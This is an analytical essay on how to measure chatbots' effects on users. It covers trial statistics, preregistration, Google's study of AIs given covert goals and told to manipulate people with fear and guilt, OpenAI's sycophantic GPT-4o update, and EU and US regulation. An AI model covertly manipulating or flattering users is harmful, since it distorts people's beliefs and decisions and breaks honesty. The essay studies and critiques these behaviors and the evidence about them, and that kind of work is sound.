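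In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbots. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person over 800 hours, so researchers use another AI to score conversations. Because rewording that AI's instructions changes the scores, researchers should settle the wording on pilot conversations and then keep it fixed. The trial also had nine combinations of chatbot and conversation type and four outcomes. Comparing every pair of combinations on every outcome would take 144 tests, and about seven of them would be significant by chance alone.

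Excluding broken conversations can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose 500 people talk to an affirming AI and 500 to a neutral one, and 200 in each group call their relative, so affirmation makes no difference. The neutral AI's safety filter cuts off the 50 angriest people in its group, only five of whom call. If the researchers drop those 50, the neutral group's rate rises from 40 percent to 43 percent (195 of 450), and affirmation seems to reduce calls by 3 points.

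### The French plan and the French paper

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered their trial of daily AI conversations with the American Economic Association on January 3, 2026, 23 days before the conversations were due to start. They filed a short entry and a nine-page plan, and stated that the plan takes precedence where the two differ.

The main calculation in the plan is, in simplified form:

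outcome after 28 days = constant + β × (asked to talk to AI) + γ × (same outcome at the start) + background + error

Here β is the intention-to-treat effect, and "background" includes age, education and household size. Fréget and colleagues also planned to repeat the analysis as a plain difference between the groups, and to calculate Lee bounds in case more people dropped out of one group than the other. They would exclude only people who failed an attention check in the first survey, which is safe because everyone took the check before random assignment.

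The plan has five primary measures: life satisfaction, two measures of loneliness, and how happy and how depressed people had felt the day before. Seven secondary measures cover relationships, meals alone and meetings with friends or relatives. If the 12 measures were independent and the conversations had no effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would give a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive. The researchers planned to use the Romano–Wolf correction, which resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest differences would be by chance. It is less strict than Bonferroni when outcomes are related. But they planned to apply it separately within three families of outcomes, so the overall chance of a false positive could still be about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³).

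The plan also includes tests of whether the effects differ by initial loneliness, remote work, gender, age and relationship status. These add at least 60 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance, and the plan doesn't correct for them. Any finding that AI hurts one group more than another is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

The plan does not cover most of the AI-specific items in the table, because participants chose their own AI tool and the researchers did not collect the conversations. Nobody will be able to tell which models the result applies to.

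The reported results followed the plan fairly closely. Every harm that Fréget and colleagues report in their abstract concerns an outcome they had listed in advance. The abstract leaves out happiness and lunches, but it can't cover 12 measures, so this is no sign of selective reporting. Readers still need all 12, with their corrected p-values, to judge the result. They should also be careful with Osmonbekov's mention of lost time with friends and family, since the planned question was how many times people had met in the past week, not for how long.

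The trial had 12,365 participants instead of the planned 10,000. Extra participants are a problem if researchers test the first 10,000, find no effect and then recruit more, which would raise the chance of a false positive from 5 to about 7 percent. This is unlikely to have happened here, because the registered dates left less than five weeks for a 28-day task.

The published *Questionnaire*, which the researchers filed in French with the plan, departs twice from the "identical" measures they had promised. Three loneliness questions have no time frame in the first survey but cover the past two weeks in the second. Both groups got the same change, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them.

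The order of the questions is more worrying. In the first survey, people rated their lives and their loneliness before any question about AI, but in the second, the AI questions come first. People who have used AI in the past four weeks must say how often they chatted with it for company when nobody else was available. More people in the treatment group would have seen that question, which could make anyone feel lonelier just before rating their loneliness. If the survey company kept this order, it may explain part of the effect, though probably less of the effect on dinners, which people only had to count. Asking about well-being first would have avoided the problem.

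### Does preregistration work?

Parapsychology, the study of things like telepathy, is a useful test of preregistration because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) found significant results in 46.6 percent of parapsychology studies that weren't preregistered and 16 percent of those that were, still about three times the rate expected by chance. If these effects aren't real, the gap suggests how many false results preregistration can prevent, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful.

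The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

Studies may disagree about whether preregistration works because some preregistrations are more detailed than others. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Preregistration alone did not reduce p-hacking (trying out analyses until one is significant), but trials with a full pre-analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking and less publication bias. A vague entry such as "we will measure well-being" leaves researchers nearly as free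 to p-hack as no entry at all. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) compared 300 preregistrations with their papers and found that the preregistrations often lacked important details.

Researchers also depart from their plans without telling anyone. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. In 52 percent of the studies, researchers had left out a hypothesis, in 57 percent they had added one, and in 18 percent they had changed the direction of one. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of 92 published studies had kept fully to their plans. Departing from a plan can be the right decision, for instance when a company withdraws the model, but readers need to know about it. They should compare the preregistration with the paper, because a line saying "this study was preregistered" doesn't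 show that the researchers followed their plan.

Some results never appear. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, traced 5,048 hypotheses from 317 trials in the registry that the French researchers used. After eight or nine years, results were available for an average of 42 percent of a trial's hypotheses, and for 32 percent in trials with more than ten hypotheses. The average was only slightly higher, at 44 percent, in trials with a full plan.

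Of the available results, 64 percent were null, which is evidence against the idea that results are missing because researchers hide null ones. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then ran an experiment on the researchers. A general reminder with an empty form had no effect on how many results were available. A form that already contained the results the team had found, with gaps for the rest, raised availability by about 6 points, and the new results were null about as often as the old ones. When researchers explained why a result was missing, the most common reason was that they had carried out the intervention but had no data on that outcome. Neglect therefore seems to matter more than concealment. Neglect could be worse in research on AI, where people have little reason to finish a paper about a chatbot that has been discontinued.

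### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

A null result, one that is not statistically significant, can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to find it. The confidence interval shows which. In UBC's student trial, with about 99 people per group, even a measured difference of exactly zero between the chatbot and the journal would have an interval of about −0.28 to 0.28 standard deviations, before adjusting for how lonely the students were at the start. The chatbot could have noticeably helped or harmed them. In the month-long British trial, the interval for the friendly AI's effect on loneliness and social ties ran from −0.02 to 0.10, which rules out a much wider range of effects.

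A company can easily get a reassuring result by running a small study. If its chatbot lowers well-being by 0.10 standard deviations, a study with 100 people per group has an 89 percent chance of finding no statistically significant effect.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any effect is too small to matter. Researchers first fix the smallest effect that matters, here 0.10 standard deviations. They then run two tests, one to rule out a harm of at least that size and one to rule out a benefit of at least that size. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, researchers conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

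Suppose a new chatbot changes well-being by −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.09. The 90 percent interval is a little narrower, from −0.13 to 0.07. The trial has ruled out a benefit of 0.10 but not a harm of 0.10. If the true effect were a harm of exactly that size, a result at least this good would still occur about 13 percent of the time. With more people, the same estimate could support other conclusions:

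| Estimate and 95% interval | Significant harm? | Harm of 0.10 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | No | No |
| −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) | No | Yes |
| −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the chatbot does harm people slightly, but by less than the amount that the researchers had decided would matter.

For an 80 percent chance of passing both tests when the true effect is zero:

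people needed per group ≈ 17.1 / (smallest effect that matters)²

That is about 1,710 people per group for a limit of 0.10 and 6,850 for 0.05. The trial in the first row had only about 530. A company that only needs to rule out harm can run one of the two tests, which takes about 1,240 people per group for a limit of 0.10.

The French trial was large enough for this. With 4,000 people per group, the interval around a measured difference of zero would have been roughly −0.04 to 0.04. But Fréget and colleagues did not say how much extra loneliness would matter. Their 0.06 was the smallest effect they could reliably detect, and they mention 0.10 only as "a common benchmark in survey experiments".

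### Who should set the limit

It is easier to debate whether a limit is acceptable when it is expressed as a number of people. Suppose 15 percent of a chatbot's users are above some threshold for serious loneliness, and scores follow a bell curve. If everyone becomes 0.10 standard deviations lonelier, the share rises to about 17.5 percent, which is about 25,000 more seriously lonely people for every million users.

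When a company tests its own product, people who don't profit from the release should set this limit, for example a panel of clinicians, statisticians and users that a regulator appoints. They should publish it with their reasons before the trial begins. Preregistering the limit stops the company from widening it after seeing the result, but not from choosing a wide one at the start. With a limit of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the inconclusive trial above would pass both tests with the same data.

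The company should still have a say in the limit, because outsiders who don't pay for the trial might set it too strictly. A limit of 0.01 would take about 171,000 people per group, which is feasible for a company with a billion users but not for a small one. The panel could reasonably accept a less precise trial from the small company because fewer people are at risk, but it should then describe the remaining uncertainty instead of calling the product harmless.

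## What release decisions and regulation ask of the evidence

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google ran an experiment with 610 British participants to find out whether the model could manipulate people (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published the full method, with results from nine studies and 10,101 people. This is a rare case in which outsiders can follow an experiment on people's beliefs and behavior through to a release decision.

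### Google's manipulation study

The studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or how they would split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then got one of three treatments:

- an AI with a covert goal, such as moving them toward the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques like stirring up fear or guilt;
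- an AI with a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make up facts;
- a set of information cards slanted toward one side, with no AI.

After at least five exchanges with the AI, or after reading the cards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen funds. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial pack of a food supplement. The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and barred participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look the groups up.

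These percentages come from the counts in the paper. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first disagreed with the AI or the cards.

| | Slanted cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
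| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Opinions changed much more than actions did. Only two of the six actions, signing the petition and staking the bonus, differed significantly between the treatments. In health, the AI that was told not to deceive people changed fewer minds than the cards did, though the difference on this outcome could be due to chance.

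Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. In finance, 49 percent of participants with the AI that was told to manipulate people strengthened an opinion they already held, compared with 17 percent of those with the cards. The first percentage is about three times the second, but the odds ratio is 4.76, which readers could mistake for almost five times as many people.

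The cards also distort the comparison between topics. In health, the same kind of AI strengthened opinions in 59 percent of people, more than in finance, but its odds ratio was only 1.04 because the cards strengthened opinions in 58 percent. The health cards imitated enthusiastic or disappointed customers ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards imitated market analysts. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. The finding that AI manipulates people best in finance may therefore be due more to the cards than to the AI. A fourth group that saw neutral information would have made the topics easier to compare. It would also have shown the AI's full effect, since the present comparison leaves out the effect of slanted text by itself.

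The comparison of countries has a similar weakness, because the researchers pooled all three treatments for this test. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to make commitments in health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. But they may have agreed to more things in general, including after reading the cards, so the result doesn't show that AI manipulates people more easily in India.

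### Manipulative cues and lasting effects

In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of replies from the AI told to manipulate people contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 percent from the other AI. Yet what participants thought or did did not differ significantly between the two AIs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations are weak evidence about cause, because the AI may have appealed to fear when people resisted.

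Another model counted the cues. It agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples but with ordinary raters on only 57 percent of difficult ones, and such errors hide real correlations. The count also covered only the policy conversations. In the health conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41 to 55 percent, so manipulative instructions can have an effect.

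The study provides almost no evidence on lasting influence. Participants did everything in one session, which ended with a video and a quiz explaining the deception. The design includes no later survey.

It is also unclear whether the acts were harmful. Participants who staked their extra dollar believed it could double, stay the same or shrink by half. If gains and losses were equally likely, staking it was the better choice on average. Participants could also stake it on any split they had chosen, including one the AI had argued against, so the AI may have raised their confidence without persuading them to choose the split it favored. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, and they use small losses as a sign of larger risks.

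### How the result counted toward the release

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 as part of its rules for handling severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, so that severe harm could reasonably follow. A lower "alert threshold" is meant to give warning. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation experiments as the foundation for testing models against the manipulation threshold.

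In the pre-release test, 421 participants talked to an AI told to persuade them, which could use manipulative techniques, and 189 saw cards instead. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their effects on people did not differ significantly. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

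That conclusion is probably right. The AI had been told to do its worst, and persuading a few people to part with a small bonus is far from severe harm. But the comparison with the older model is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the difference would have had to be about 10 percentage points or more for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, on an outcome that half of people show. Each measure of opinion change applied to only some participants, so for those measures the figure is closer to 14 points. An equivalence test would have shown this limitation. Google's report also gives no number for the alert threshold, so readers can't judge how close the model came to it.

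The threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions", and one conversation tests only the beginning of that change. The threshold also concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A model that flatters its users so much that they lose friends over several months could stay far below it, because nobody set out to manipulate anyone. Google has other policies for less severe risks, but the published threshold would not stop that model's release.

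The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". It adds a tier of lower thresholds for some risks, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen pages on manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes a section on independent outside testing.

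### The update that users liked

OpenAI's original framework for severe risks tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and AI autonomy. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the list and said it would instead rely on rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion does most of its damage through many small effects, so a threshold for catastrophes may be the wrong tool. But without a threshold, there is no test for persuasion that a model must pass before release.

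Ten days after that change, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT very sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that its standard automated tests had looked good and that people who tried the update in product tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the favorable results. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreement.

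The product tests correctly measured whether people liked the new version, but OpenAI used them to judge whether it was good for people, which is a different estimand. More participants would only have confirmed that people enjoyed the flattery. An afternoon spent scoring replies for sycophancy would have caught the problem. OpenAI did not need a two-month trial, because long trials are for harms that nobody can see by reading the replies.

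OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. In October 2025 it said it would also test whether new models encourage emotional reliance, by scoring their replies. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, participants rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument by an AI or a human. The experiment measured a single, immediate change of opinion, and the models it used are now long out of date. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

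Outside groups also test models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measures whether models try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. In August 2025, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost always tried on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models tried less often, while later Gemini models tried more often. Outside groups can run a test like this on each new model in a day, but it can't show whether anybody would be persuaded.

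### When models change faster than trials finish

Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, at the start of October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It announced another on October 28 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and by mid-November it had released four models in seven weeks. A trial with a month of assigned use and a survey a month later takes two months, not counting recruitment and analysis. If Google had started such a trial the day it released Argon, it would have released three newer models before the last survey.

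One answer is to run the long trial on one model in a family and assume that the others behave similarly. Google's framework does something similar for severe risks. It requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable. Google judges this by things like a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks.

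A model's size and family are poor guides to how persuasive it is. *How do AI models persuade?*, which reports experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute with 19 models, compares two versions of one model that were released seven months apart. They were the same size but differed in post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. GPT-4o's sycophantic update was also a new version of an existing model. A company that relies on a new version's resemblance to one it tested for months should therefore at least run a short experiment comparing the two.

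Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline, a problem medical researchers call biocreep. Suppose a company accepts a new version if it lowers well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations compared with the previous one. Four versions in a row could each pass while lowering well-being by 0.04, for a total decline of 0.16, more than three times the limit. Comparing every version with the same older model avoids this, although the company then has to keep that model running.

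Another answer is a validated proxy, a quick measurement that predicts the slow outcome. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that manipulative cues might become one. A proxy can seem sensible and still fail to predict the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

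To validate a short-term effect of AI as a proxy for a long-term one, researchers need many pairs of results, each giving the short-term and long-term effects of the same model. With only ten pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the proxy might be excellent or nearly useless. Researchers therefore need to run dozens of long trials before they can safely rely on the proxy instead. Simulated users don't remove that need. When a model played the participant in Google's policy conversations, 64.5 percent of the manipulative AI's replies contained manipulative cues, more than double the rate with real people.

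A company can also release a model in stages. Kovacs reports that Google gave Argon first to vetted cybersecurity defenders, which makes sense for a model that might help hackers. But that release would tell Google little about the model's effects on loneliness or family quarrels, because security professionals are not typical users and access was not assigned at random. To study influence, the company would have to pick the first users by lottery and make everyone else wait. The comparison would last only as long as the wait, and few companies will hold back a new model for two months while their competitors release theirs.

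That leaves trials after release, with a holdout group that stays on the old version. They can run for as long as necessary, on the product's actual users. But by the time a trial shows that the new model harms people, millions will already have used it, and the company may have replaced it. The result would still help with the next model, which will probably have been trained in a similar way. I think this is the most realistic option for slow effects, but only if the company writes down beforehand which result would make it withdraw or change the model, because otherwise it can always find a reason to wait for more data.

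### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The first two bans in the EU's AI Act concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers those that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

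A manipulative technique alone is not enough. Under the first ban, the system must also materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be "reasonably likely" to cause it. Each of these elements needs its own kind of evidence:

| Element | Evidence that bears on it |
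|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Conversations, system prompts, company documents |
| Impaired ability to decide | Whether people understood the facts and noticed the AI's aim |
| A decision they would not otherwise have taken | A randomized comparison with a neutral AI or no AI |
| Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Medical and financial records, incident reports, estimates of how many people are affected |

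Random assignment can test the third element, at least for a group. If 60 percent of people using a manipulative AI buy a useless supplement, compared with 50 percent of people without it, the AI changed the decisions of at least one person in ten. The result doesn't identify those people, but the law also protects "a group of persons". Google's manipulation study provides this kind of evidence, though its control group read slanted cards.

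The fourth element is much harder to test, because no ethics committee will approve an experiment that is likely to cause significant harm. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold than the law does. They also count the use of manipulative techniques as a harm in itself, which Article 5 does not. A regulator will have to combine experiments that show a change in behavior with other evidence of what those changes lead to.

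The European Commission published guidelines in February 2025 on how it interprets the article, though they don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a company can breach the article without intending to manipulate anyone, because a distorting effect is enough. An AI may also pick up manipulative techniques during training without its maker intending it. Ordinary persuasion that is open about its aims remains legal. Whether a harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how vulnerable the people are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. One example in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that gets people to exercise dangerously hard.

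The Act's introductory text includes harms that accumulate over time, so duration and repetition both matter under this law. A study of one conversation can't detect such harms, so neither a company nor a regulator can rely on one to show whether they occurred.

### The Code of Practice

The Act has separate duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the duties in August 2026.

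The safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, on a large scale or among important decision-makers, especially over several exchanges and where people can't tell it is happening. Signatories must assess their models before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Experiments with people are one of several methods they can use.

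The Code leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they gather evidence. Google's experiment fits the Code's description quite well. Participants had several exchanges with an AI that had a covert goal, which they often failed to notice. In the policy studies, they rated the AI told to manipulate them 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective. But the Code doesn't require a follow-up after a month, and its focus on large-scale manipulation makes it poorly suited to cases where a person slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

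Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the AI Act overlooks AI companions, partly because its prohibitions concentrate on workplaces and schools. That is true of the ban on emotion recognition, but the bans on manipulation apply everywhere, including at home. The harder problem will be proving that a companion impairs its user's decisions when she says she knows it is an AI and likes it.

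### Companion chatbots in the United States

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, avoids that problem by regulating a type of product, so nobody has to prove that a particular chatbot harmed or manipulated anyone. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing suicide, make clear that users are talking to an AI, and regularly remind minors of this. They must also use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts and, from 2027, report on their suicide protocols. New York has a similar law on AI companions.

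These duties are easy to meet, but it is unclear whether they work. The Bennett School doubts that disclosure will do much, and quotes a Reddit user who knows that her partner is an AI and considers the relationship real. In the experiment with sycophantic chatbots, warning labels did not reduce the chatbots' influence, which also suggests that disclosure may do little. Companies could easily test reminders by randomly varying their frequency and wording. California could have asked for such a trial in its law.

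A second California bill, AB 1064, would have gone further by keeping companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of things like encouraging self-harm. The evidence would have come mostly from trying to provoke the model, since a single bad reply shows what it is capable of. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that children can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state stops them from using it.

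Lawsuits need yet another kind of evidence. A family that sues over a suicide has to show that the chatbot contributed to one person's death, whereas trials and case-control studies measure averages. Courts sometimes connect the two with a rule of thumb:

probability that the exposure caused a given case ≈ (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among others. If heavy chatbot users had 2.4 times other people's risk of a psychotic episode, as in the invented case-control study, the result would be 1.4 / 2.4, or 58 percent, which would narrowly meet the "more likely than not" standard of American civil law. But the formula holds only if the chatbot caused the whole difference in risk, which a case-control study can't establish.

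### Acting before the long trials exist

Governments don't always have to wait for better evidence before they make rules. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, already prohibits some AI practices that are "reasonably likely" to cause harm. The strongest reason not to wait is that some of the evidence will never come. Nobody could ethically run a long randomized trial of a dangerous chatbot with suicidal teenagers, so a government that insists on one will never act. Waiting also favors companies that don't run trials, since they hold most of the data and can point out that nobody has proved harm.

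On the other hand, people have been quite bad at predicting what AI does to its users. Four out of five researchers expected AI advice to push people's decisions further apart, but it brought them closer together. Eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved political opinions. A rule based on what seems likely could therefore take away something useful. Bennett School cites figures showing that 16,522 people in England had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, and for them a ban on AI companions may not be the cautious choice. It also notes that the UK Council for Psychotherapy wants the government to invest in public AI companions.

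I think acting early is justified when a rule imposes little burden and is easy to undo, like a suicide protocol or a reminder. Short experiments that show a plausible mechanism, together with credible reports of serious harm, seem to be enough evidence for such a rule. A rule that takes a popular product away from millions of adults needs stronger evidence. In both cases, the legislature can set an expiry date and require trials to justify renewing the rule, which gives companies a reason to run them.

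### Who runs the study and who may publish it

Google designed the manipulation study of its own model, recruited the participants, analyzed the data, and decided whether to publish and what to include. The ethics committee belongs to Google DeepMind, although outside academics chair it. To their credit, the researchers published their materials and many results unfavorable to the model, and they aim to release the data.

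Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro before its release, using about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They scored the model's replies but did not measure its effect on people. The Code of Practice also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator.

A company can withhold unfavorable results when only it sees them, as Meta may have done. According to filings in a lawsuit by American school districts, which Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who gave up Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the findings. Internally, the company blamed the results on negative media coverage, and one employee compared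 staying silent to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

Meta's objection is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook makes them miserable may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. But giving the control group a shorter break reduces this problem, and outside academics and Meta ran a study with that design around the 2020 American election. Users who left Facebook for six weeks had a slightly better emotional state than those who left for one week (0.06 standard deviations). This result was published, and the academics had the final say over the content of the papers.

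Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, called even that arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff handled the raw data and the academics could investigate only what Meta let them. Outside researchers who study chatbots face the same problem, since they can't randomize the users of a commercial product or test an unreleased model unless the company agrees. Government institutes are in a somewhat better position. The British institute could compare 19 models from competing developers in its persuasion experiments, and it published the results with university researchers in *Science*.

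Companies can fairly object to opening everything up, because conversations with chatbots are extremely private and outsiders could leak plans for unreleased products. Executives may also conclude from the Meta case that it is safer not to commission studies, since lawyers can quote from any that exist. If studies were compulsory, companies couldn't avoid that risk by not doing them.

Medicine has a workable model for company-funded trials. A drug company pays for its trials and often runs them, but American law requires it to register most of them at the start and post the results, usually within a year of the trial's end. For an AI trial, a regulator could have an independent team hold the random assignments and survey data, with conversations kept on secure machines. The company could have thirty days to check a paper for errors and private information, but it should not be able to stop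 publication. The preregistration should be public from the first day, so that people would notice if the results never appeared.
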